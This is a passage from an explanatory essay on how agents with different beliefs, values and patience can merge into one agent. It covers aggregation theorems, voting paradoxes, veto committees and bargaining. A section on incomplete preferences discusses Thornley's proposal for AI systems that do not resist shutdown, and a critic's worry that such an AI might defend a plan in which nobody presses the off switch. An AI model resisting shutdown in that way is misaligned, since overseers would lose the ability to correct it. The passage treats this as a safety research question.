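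Another reviewer doubted that people would want such an agent, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The reviewer also questioned whether owners could state their beliefs precisely enough for the mechanism to work.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

A simpler approach would be to average the parties' probabilities, average their utilities, and build an ordinary agent from the results. Economists had shown long before that this causes problems. Alice and Bob's average probability of a red cake is 50%. At that probability, awarding the cake by colour gives each of them an expected 15, so the agent scores that option at 15 whatever weights it gives their utilities. It therefore shares the cake, although Alice and Bob would both prefer to have it awarded by colour.

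Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that the difficulty is general. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief that all its members share and always chooses an option on the Pareto frontier. A group can meet all these conditions only by taking its beliefs from a single member.

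A bet for money shows how this happens. Suppose Alice and Bob care only about their expected winnings, and the group gives Alice's winnings a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4. They consider a bet in which Bob pays Alice $1 if the cake is red and Alice pays Bob $8 if it is green. Alice expects to gain 10 cents and Bob expects to gain $7.10, so both want it. The bet only moves money between them, and the group gives Alice's dollars more weight, so it approves only if it also expects Alice to gain. That requires a probability of red above 8/9, or about 89%. As the $8 rises towards $9, the required probability rises towards 90%, which is Alice's belief. If the group's probability were above 90%, it would be more confident than either member. So once Alice's winnings count for even slightly more than Bob's, the group has to adopt her beliefs completely.

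Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found similar results in the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, which derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. If the group must follow its members only when they all strictly prefer the same option, the only solution is a dictator. If it must also follow those who have a preference when the rest are indifferent, even dictatorship fails, because the dictator may be indifferent where others are not.

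These results hold only when the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, and the rivals in most mergers differ in both. If Alice and Bob wanted exactly the same thing and disagreed only about how to get it, an agent with their average beliefs would work well. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a broader class of groups with more flexible preferences also can't respect unanimity without ignoring some members. Critch and Russell avoid dictatorship by giving up the separation between beliefs and values, since under their rule the parties' beliefs affect how much their values count.

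### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Another response is to deny that the group should always respect unanimity. Mongin coined the phrase "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice only because they disagree about the facts. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Their agreement gives little reason to think that war is a good idea.

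Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, set out to separate such cases from useful trade. They compare three deals:

- Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit.
- Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They bet a dollar each.
- Agnes has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but can't bear the risk. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, puts it at only 30%. He supplies the million in return for half the profit.

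The fruit swap and the oil bet have the same equations, but two-thirds and one-third are strengths of taste in the swap and probabilities in the bet. The swap can make sense without anyone being mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil. Agnes and Barry also disagree, but both would still want to go ahead with their deal if they agreed that the chance of success was 90%.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the usual one, which is that everyone affected must prefer the change given their own beliefs. There must also be a single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it, even if none of them believes those probabilities. The fruit swap and the start-up pass this test, but the oil bet fails.

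Alice and Bob's cake policy also fails. If both gave red the same probability p, Alice would expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). These sum to 30, so they can't both exceed the 20 that each gets from sharing. By this standard, the agreement that Critch and Russell's theorem relies on is spurious, and a group has no duty to honour it.

Checking this standard requires the merging parties' utilities but not their beliefs, so nobody can pass the test by lying about a probability. But the standard applies only to particular changes and doesn't rank every pair of options, so it can't be a merged agent's complete objective. Gilboa and colleagues point to a 2004 result that does provide a complete objective. If the group has to respect unanimity only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities, it can average their beliefs and utilities after all, and a merged agent that did this would share the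 cake.

Economists haven't settled on one version of the condition. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter one, which requires everyone to prefer the change under every participant's beliefs. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original condition may be too narrow for people who can't put exact probabilities on events. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who reach a spurious agreement even though they consider the same range of probabilities possible.

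Whether a merged agent should bet depends largely on who has to approve it. A regulator or a court has good reason to discount an agreement that exists only because someone is mistaken. But if Alice and Bob choose for themselves, each sees the no-betting agent as 7 points worse than the alternative. They could also get around the ban by betting with each other before the merger, with the winner to collect the loser's half of the cake. So a merger that leaves out the bet is stable only if the parties can't bet elsewhere, or if learning of the disagreement makes them doubt their own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues raise that last possibility but set it aside to study agents who keep their probabilities.

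### Differing patience

Merging agents may agree about every fact and still disagree about how much the future matters. Economists usually describe patience with a discount factor, the value today of one unit of utility a period from now. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values a unit one period away at 0.9, a unit two periods away at 0.81, and so on. Such an agent is consistent over time. If it would rather wait for the larger of two future rewards, it will still want to wait when the smaller one becomes available.

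A weighted sum of two consistent agents needn't be consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show this with a couple called Constantine and Patience, and slightly different numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9, and the merged agent weights them equally. It can take a reward worth 10 to each of them, or wait one more period for a reward worth 13 to each. On its own, the impatient agent would always take the 10, because it values 13 a period later at only 6.5. The patient agent would always wait, because to it the 13 is worth 11.7. The merged agent's choice depends on how far away the rewards are:

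| When the 10 is available | Value today of the 10 | Value today of 13 one period later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.00 | 9.10 | Take the 10 |
| Period 1 | 7.00 | 6.89 | Take the 10 |
| Period 2 | 5.30 | 5.55 | Wait |
| Period 10 | 1.75 | 2.04 | Wait |

Today, the merged agent prefers 13 in period 11 to 10 in period 10. But if it still weights the two original agents equally when period 10 arrives, it faces the choice in the first row and takes the 10. The impatient agent hardly cares about anything ten periods away, so the patient agent's preferences mostly determine distant choices, while both agents' preferences matter for immediate ones. Economists call this present bias, and people show it when they plan to start saving next year and then don't.

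Jackson and Yariv prove that any collective utility function that respects unanimity, not just a weighted sum, must be inconsistent in their sense unless it follows one member. They compare this to Mongin's result, with periods in place of possible states of the world and discount factors in place of probabilities. Such disagreement is common. They cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will, which gives the couple different reasons to save.

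In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) also asked laboratory subjects to choose payments on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's impossibility result depends on a hidden assumption that the group judges the future in the same way at every date, as if each day were the first. Without that requirement, a group can be consistent and still give weight to every member. It has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period, which amounts to sticking with the plan it chose at the start. By period 10, this merged agent compares 10 now with 13 × 0.899, or about 11.7, next period, so it waits as planned.

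The drawback is that the patient agent gradually takes over. If the two agents start with equal weights, the patient agent's share of the total weight rises to 64% after one period, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. The calculation is the same as for the cake, but with discount factors in place of probabilities. The impatient agent accepts the arrangement because it gets more influence early on in return for giving up influence over a future it barely values.

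Once that future arrives, the impatient agent may like the arrangement less. Millner and Heal defend it with the story of Ada and Bertha, 60-year-old twins who inherit a fortune in equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who gave the sisters equal weights again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. They think most people would find this unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

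They also argue that the laboratory experiment couldn't show whether people would abandon a plan, because the subjects chose once between fixed streams of payments and didn't choose again after the first payment arrived. Millner and Heal find better evidence in a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. The study rejected a model in which a household applies one discount factor with constant weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights shift as the consistency formula requires.

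Millner and Heal think fresh weights make more sense for describing decisions across generations. If a country finds a large oil field, each generation will decide how much to extract by balancing the opinions of the people alive at the time, and earlier generations can't hold it to their plan. A merged agent is closer to the twins' case because it has a definite founding date and a fixed set of founders, and it can commit to the original weights when they build it.

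## Can a committee become a single consistent agent?

Parties can merge their objectives by weighted sum only if they know how strongly each of them wants each outcome. Many groups lack this information. Voters usually submit only rankings, and judges on a panel answer yes or no. Such groups can fail to act as one agent even when every member is consistent and all members agree about probabilities.

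Suppose three business partners want to open an office and rank the possible cities as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Amsterdam | Berlin | Copenhagen |
| Quinn | Berlin | Copenhagen | Amsterdam |
| Rosa | Copenhagen | Amsterdam | Berlin |

Two of the three partners prefer Amsterdam to Berlin, two prefer Berlin to Copenhagen, and two prefer Copenhagen to Amsterdam. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes has great influence over the result. If the partners first compare Amsterdam with Berlin and then put the winner against Copenhagen, Copenhagen wins. If they start with Berlin and Copenhagen, Amsterdam wins.

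A cycle can also cost the group money. Suppose the partners hold a lease in Amsterdam, and a broker offers to swap it for one in Copenhagen, then Berlin, then Amsterdam again, charging €100 each time. A majority accepts every swap, so the partners end up back where they started and €300 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. These partners could have avoided this by looking ahead and stopping at Copenhagen. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore sets a stricter test, under which the victim must lose even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

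### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. In 1951 he proved that, with several voters and at least three options, no procedure meets all five of the following conditions, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for any rankings people might have. With three options, three people and ties allowed, there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
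- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

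Majority voting fails to produce a social ordering. The Borda count, which awards points for each place on a voter's list, fails independence. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. If first place earns four points, second place three and so on, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed which of A and B they prefer.

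Arrow's theorem assumes separate individuals in three places. It starts from a fixed, numbered list of people. Unrestricted domain lets each person's ranking vary independently of the others', so the procedure must handle every possible conflict among them. Non-dictatorship requires that no one person's preferences always override those of the rest.

If the three partners merge into one voter, the group can copy that voter's ranking. This rule always gives a ranking, respects unanimity and treats each pair of options separately. The merged voter meets the formal definition of a dictator, but this is harmless because there are no other voters to overrule.

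The partners still have to decide how the merged voter will rank the cities, and Arrow's theorem applies to any general rule they use to do so. But a merger can succeed because the partners only have to settle the one conflict they have, and they can use more information than rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers each option doesn't remove the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people. When merging agents bargain over the weights in a weighted sum, they are in effect agreeing on such a comparison.

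Majority voting gives some groups consistent preferences. If the partners disagreed only about how much to spend, and each disliked a budget more the further it was from their own ideal, the middle partner's favourite would beat every alternative in a majority vote. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never cycles in such cases, as long as the number of voters is odd.

Another way out is to relax social ordering so that strict preferences still have to be transitive (if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) but ties don't. Allan Gibbard showed that this leaves only what he called "liberum veto oligarchies", in which some members of the group are oligarchs. The group adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and any oligarch who prefers A to B can stop the group from strictly preferring B to A.

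### Three judges and a contract

Yes-or-no judgments cause a similar problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
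|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them, but wins if it votes only on the verdict.

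Voting on each premise and deriving the conclusion keeps a group consistent, but it can commit the group to something every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. One doubts that the danger is serious, another that the device works, and the third that the loss is bearable. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the group gives up the pay rise even though all three members oppose doing so.

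A group can also get into this position gradually. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it won't borrow, it has then committed itself to cut other spending, which most of its members may never have wanted.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider groups of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, as well as whether both are true. They require the group's procedure to accept any consistent judgments from the members, treat all members alike and treat all claims alike, so that the same pattern of votes produces the same answer on every claim. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

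List and Pettit explain in a 2004 article, also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply straightforwardly to linked judgments like these. Mongin writes in *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) that their result was the first of many, and that the resulting theory generalises social choice from preferences to judgments of all kinds.

A group that wants to reason as one agent therefore has to give something up. List and Pettit find four workable options:

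- Its members can discuss the questions until their views line up. If they could stand in a row so that, on every question, all the yes votes were on one side, the majority would always agree with the person in the middle (again assuming an odd number).
- It can give one person or a small board the final say, as companies do with their directors.
- It can vote only on certain premises and derive the rest. But members may disagree about which questions are the premises.
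- It can stay silent unless a large majority agrees. With *k* questions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* is always consistent. Each accepted judgment then has fewer than 1/*k* of the members against it, so at least one member must agree with all of them.

For the court's three questions, the last option requires more than two thirds of the votes, so all three judges on the panel must agree. In the example, the court would decide nothing. Giving someone authority or putting the premises first produces a verdict, but the group will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

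This theorem would not apply to a single merged judge either, since it concerns groups of at least two. Whoever creates the merged judge would still have to decide whether it should find the defendant liable.

### Members with vetoes

Similar conflicts can arise inside one person. In 1954 Kenneth May suggested that people's preferences sometimes form cycles because people compare options by several criteria and choose whichever wins on most of them. On this view, each criterion works like one of the three partners' votes on cities.

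Cycles disappear if every member has a veto. In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth described a committee of two that swaps one pizza for another only if both members agree. One member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but it will never swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse. Nobody can take its money by leading it through a cycle of trades, because it accepts only swaps that leave no member worse off.

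Yet no ordinary utility function describes this committee. If pepperoni and mushroom had the same utility, one extra slice of pepperoni would be enough to make the committee switch from mushroom, but the mushroom lover would still refuse. The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it neither ranks the two options nor is indifferent between them. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences without cycles, as long as there are finitely many options.

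Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Each trader can refuse a deal that would make them worse off, so the market as a whole doesn't give up money for nothing. But what it will buy or sell depends on which traders have become rich, and the market has no preference about how its wealth is distributed among them.

### Trading the vetoes away

Wentworth later changed sides, persuaded by Nate Soares, another AI researcher. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members of a veto committee can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that such agreements turn the committee into a utility maximiser. Their example uses themselves and another pizza, and gives each topping these utilities:

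| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza and swap it for another only when both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. "No preference" can't mean equal utility here, because mushroom and pepperoni would then both equal anchovy, and so each other, even though John and David both prefer pepperoni.

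Now suppose John agrees to allow a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees to allow a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both might sign this contract if they are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza with only anchovy on offer, or an anchovy pizza with only pepperoni on offer. With their vetoes they always keep the pizza they have, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. Under the contract they always swap, which raises those averages to 2.5 and 2.

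The contract is worse for David if pepperoni offers are more common. If they arise three quarters of the time, signing lowers his average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with a probability of only one third, and they draw lots as soon as they sign. They will then have anchovy three quarters of the time, as before, but pepperoni instead of mushroom in the remaining quarter. This raises David's average from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

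Whichever way the draw goes, a utility function now describes the committee. If David loses his veto, pepperoni ranks above anchovy, which ranks above mushroom. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy can have the same utility, above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. The members then have a reason to keep signing contracts until no such gaps in the committee's preferences remain. As with the coin toss for the ten cakes, the draw happens before the group starts acting as a single maximiser.

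Wentworth and Lorell say their argument is intuitive rather than rigorous, and point out several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both will accept, although they might fix this by betting with each other. If there are many gaps to fill, they also have to bargain over which contract to sign, and the bargaining could fail.

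### In defence of incomplete preferences

Much of the interest in this argument comes from AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being switched off. He hopes that an AI with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, even when one option is made slightly better, would have no reason to interfere with the off switch. If capable agents always come to have complete preferences, this safeguard won't last.

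Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that agents can avoid needless losses without having complete preferences, which would require them to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar. This person might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley's remedy is a rule never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this rule, the person would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Following the rule never requires acting against a preference, provided the person's strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers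 and their own later choices.

Thornley answered Wentworth and Lorell along the same lines, arguing that an agent that foresees the offers can choose a good plan without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee them won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a set of theorems about a similar rule. Among the acceptable plans still open to it, the agent picks any that wasn't worse than another of them earlier on. The theorems show that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

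The agent might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict what it will eat, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. When the agent meets options it hadn't known about, its earlier choices can settle some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that, under certain conditions, others always remain. One critic replied that this misses the point for AI safety, because an AI that arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and sticks to it, may defend the switch as firmly as if it had wanted that outcome all along.

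Thornley and Petersen's replies work better for a single agent than for a committee. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni only by first accepting anchovy. A single agent that can't rank anchovy against the other two can make both swaps without going against any preference. But David strictly prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so once they have the anchovy pizza, he can veto the second swap. John will foresee this and veto the first. A single agent needs only foresight to complete the plan, but the committee also needs a way to hold David to it. A contract covering these two swaps is enough, so the committee doesn't need a complete ranking of toppings.

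### Groups and members of the same kind

Wentworth and Lorell's contract turns a group of utility maximisers into another utility maximiser. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, wants a theory in which groups are always the same kind of thing as their members. Kulveit (2024) points out in *Hierarchical Agency* that agents often consist of other agents, as states consist of citizens and companies of departments. Kulveit counts a group as an agent when treating it as having beliefs and goals helps predict its behaviour.

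Kulveit makes three demands of a theory. Agents at every level should be the same type of mathematical object, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" isn't good enough. The objects should represent something like goals and beliefs. And the theory should be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between a group and its members, or a group that becomes more of an agent at their expense. The methods discussed so far do unevenly on the demand for a single type:

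| Method | What each member has | What the group has | Same type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A utility function | A utility function | Yes |
| Pooling probabilities | A distribution over outcomes | A distribution over outcomes | Yes |
| Majority vote on options | A ranking | A ranking or a cycle | Not always |
| Large majority on each claim | Complete judgments | Judgments with gaps | Not always |
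| Vetoes | Complete preferences | Preferences with gaps | Not always |
| Vetoes, then contracts | A utility function | A utility function | Yes, if bargaining succeeds |

Veto committees do pass if their members may also have gaps in their preferences. A committee made up of veto committees approves a swap only when no member of any of them objects, so it is itself a larger veto committee.

The weighted sum represents conflict between a group and its members poorly, because a complete merger leaves no members for the group to be in conflict with. Pooling does better, since in Lee, Kondor and Ngo's model a pool can benefit while some of the smaller agents inside it lose. But the model describes each agent by a single distribution, which doesn't separate what the agent wants from what it expects.

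Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) instead treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that bargain with one another. A goal that gained influence early can keep it after the others have become more sophisticated, much as childhood goals still affect what an adult does. Influenced by Garrabrant's arguments about bargaining, Ngo doubts that the resulting agent has to obey the axioms of expected utility. The proposal is still informal, and Ngo considers it difficult to explain why the smaller agents would keep their agreements without outside enforcement.

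A reviewer of Kulveit's essay suggested a test that applies equally to individuals and groups. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice available. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player passes the test individually, because someone who expects the other to exploit any predictable choice has good reason to toss. But the pair fails, because their tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, and no utility function can rate that mixture above the best of the four. If each player chooses a fixed side instead, the pair passes too.

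## How are the weights set, and does merging win a better deal?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights in a merged agent's utility function, so the parties have to bargain over them. John Nash published the standard theory of such bargaining in 1950. It uses only what each party could get from a deal and what each gets without one, which is called the disagreement point.

### Nash's solution

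Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement utilities, d₁ and d₂:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Changing the unit or zero point of either utility function doesn't change the outcome. Removing options that the parties didn't choose doesn't change it either.

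Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 hectares of land and get nothing if they can't agree. Alice's utility is the number of hectares she gets, x. Bob has diminishing returns, so his utility is the square root of his hectares, √(100 − x). The product of their utilities, x√(100 − x), is highest when 2(100 − x) = x, which gives Alice 66.7 hectares and Bob 33.3.

At that point, moving a little more land to Alice raises her gain by the same percentage as it lowers Bob's. One hectare is 1.5% of Alice's gain. It is 3% of Bob's land, but losing 3% of his land costs him only about 1.5% of his utility. For a weighted sum to peak at the same point, equal percentage changes in the two gains must count equally. Each party's weight is therefore proportional to one divided by its gain:

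w₁ = 1 ÷ (U₁ − d₁) and w₂ = 1 ÷ (U₂ − d₂)

Alice's gain is 66.7 and Bob's is √33.3, or 5.77, so Bob's weight is about 11.5 times Alice's. The merged agent maximises x + 11.5√(100 − x), and it picks the same split as Nash's rule:

| Alice's hectares | Bob's hectares | Product of gains | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 353.6 | 131.6 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 384.9 | 133.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 357.8 | 131.6 |

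Bob's utility runs from 0 to 10 and Alice's from 0 to 100. Most of Bob's larger weight corrects for that difference, so it doesn't mean that the agent favours him. In the prisoner's dilemma with Column's payoffs multiplied by ten, mutual cooperation gains Row 2 and Column 20 over mutual defection, so the formula gives Column the one-tenth weight that restored cooperation.

Bob gets less land because his diminishing returns make him more willing to settle for a small share than to risk getting nothing. He would do better by hiding his diminishing returns if Alice couldn't check.

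The weights are only sure to match Nash's rule for the bargain that produced them. If Alice and Bob merge and the land then turns out to cover 400 hectares, the merged agent still gives Bob 33.3 and Alice 366.7, because each hectare beyond Bob's first 33.3 adds more to the weighted sum if Alice gets it. If there are only 20 hectares, Bob gets them all. Nash's rule would have given Bob a third in both cases. Parties who are unsure how much they will share should bargain over complete plans that cover each possible amount, using expected gains. For Alice and Bob's ten cakes, Nash's rule picks five each, but they have to fix that split separately because no weights would make the merged agent prefer it.

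Other theories of bargaining give different weights. Some economists reject Nash's condition about options that disappear, because a party's best possible outcome seems relevant to what it should get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each party the same fraction of its highest possible gain. Alice then gets 61.8 hectares and Bob gets 38.2, which gives each of them 61.8% of their highest possible gain. Bob's weight rises from 11.5 to 12.4 times Alice's.

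### Threats

Nash's rule rewards a party for making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose Alice can damage Bob's existing property if the talks fail, which would lower his disagreement utility from 0 to −2 and leave hers unchanged. The product x(√(100 − x) + 2) is then highest when Alice gets 73.5 hectares, and Bob's weight falls from 11.5 to 10.3 times Alice's. She gains almost 7 hectares without carrying out the threat.

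A threat can work even if carrying it out would also hurt the party making it. Alice's threat would reduce Bob's original gain of 5.77 by about 35%. It improves her deal as long as carrying it out would reduce her own original gain by less than 35%, or about 23 units. If she would lose exactly that much, the split returns to 66.7 and 33.3.

Alice also has to convince Bob that she would act on the threat, since she has no reason to give up 20 units for revenge once the talks have failed. In a 1953 extension of the theory, Nash assumed that both parties commit to their threats before they bargain.

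Each party also has a reason to build weapons before the talks. If both could predict how an arms race and a war would turn out, they could skip them and set the weights based on the predicted outcome. But a party with a secret weapon may be unable to prove that it has one without helping the other side defend against it. A complete merger also makes the effects of a threat last, because the merged agent keeps the weights it started with, while someone who signs a bad contract under threat may be able to renegotiate once the danger has passed.

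### When two bargainers become one

Suppose Priya, Quinn and Rosa can share a prize worth 1 if all three agree, and otherwise get nothing. Each person's utility is proportional to their share. Nash's rule maximises the product of the three shares, so each gets a third. If Quinn and Rosa merge into one bargainer, Priya gets half and the merged pair gets half. That leaves Quinn and Rosa with a quarter each, less than they had apart. Harsanyi described this result in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox.

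Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, extend Nash's solution to coalitions. They treat a coalition as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. This explains the paradox without removing it. Their rule maximises a product in which each person's gain has an exponent of one divided by the size of that person's group. For Priya alone and Quinn and Rosa together, the product is

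p × q^½ × r^½

which is highest at a half for Priya and a quarter each for the others. The result doesn't depend on one choice of formula. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, prove that several rules that economists had developed separately give the same answer in bargaining problems of this kind. They add that the paradox matters less when members can't leave their groups, as when countries made up of local governments negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions.

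*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is at least 0. If α is 0, every group counts equally and the paradox remains. If α is 1, a pair counts twice as much as one person, so Quinn and Rosa together get two thirds and neither gain nor lose by merging. If α is 2, they get four fifths.

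Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, gives a reason to weight coalitions by size. If everyone keeps the same chance of making proposals after joining a coalition, the coalition's weight is proportional to its number of members. The paradox then disappears in convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one.

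These repairs suit a trade union better than a complete merger, because a union's members still exist and can still make proposals. Quinn and Rosa's merged agent can make only one proposal at a time, and Priya may see no reason to count it as two people. If she did, any agent could ask for more by claiming to have had more founders.

Having more people in a group can even be a disadvantage. Sethi and Yoo (2020) model two groups that take turns making offers and find that the smaller a group is, the more it can extract. They conclude that dictatorships have an advantage over democracies in bargaining. This is consistent with Harsanyi's result. Quinn and Rosa lose by merging because the number of sides falls from three to two, whereas Sethi and Yoo's model has two sides whatever the size of the groups.

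Parties that merge after bargaining in separate negotiations still have a seat in each. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, show that merging can then strengthen them. Their main example is cable television operators in two separate markets. The gain can come from attitudes to risk. Suppose each operator bargains with a different broadcaster over $100. The operators have the same square-root utility as Bob, and the broadcasters' utilities are proportional to money. Each operator gets $33.30 on its own. If the operators merge and share everything equally, the merged firm can count on income from one market while it bargains in the other, so it has less to fear from a failed deal. If each broadcaster expects the other deal to go through, the firm gets about $46 in each market.

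Merging can also benefit a pair who could earn something without the third person. The solution in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) maximises the product of individual gains while giving every coalition at least what it could get by leaving. Suppose Quinn and Rosa could earn 0.8 without Priya. Equal thirds would give them only 0.67, so the solution raises their joint share to 0.8 and gives Priya 0.2. If they merge, the 0.8 becomes the merged agent's disagreement point. The merged agent then splits the remaining 0.2 equally with Priya and ends up with 0.9. In this three-person case, merging helps whenever the pair could earn more than a third of the prize without Priya.

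### The Shapley value

Coalition theory starts with what every possible group of players can earn. Under the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, each player's share of the total is the average amount it adds when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose any two of Priya, Quinn and Rosa can win the prize by majority vote. Whoever arrives second completes a majority and adds the full value of the prize, 1, while the others add nothing. Each person is second in a third of the possible arrival orders, so each gets a third of the prize. If Quinn and Rosa merge, the merged player has a majority alone and gets the whole prize, so their joint share rises from two thirds to 1.

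If winning takes all three votes, the last player to arrive adds 1, so each again gets a third. But now if Quinn and Rosa merge, there are two players who both have a veto, and each arrives last half the time. Quinn and Rosa's joint share falls from two thirds to a half, as in Harsanyi's paradox.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, explains when two players gain by putting their resources in the hands of one of them. This depends on their complementarity, which is how much more they add together than separately. The pair gains from merging if the other players reduce this complementarity and loses if the others increase it. Under majority rule, Quinn and Rosa can win together but not separately when Priya is absent, so their complementarity is 1. When Priya is present, either of them can complete a majority, so their separate contributions sum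 to 2. Together they still add only 1, so their complementarity falls to −1.

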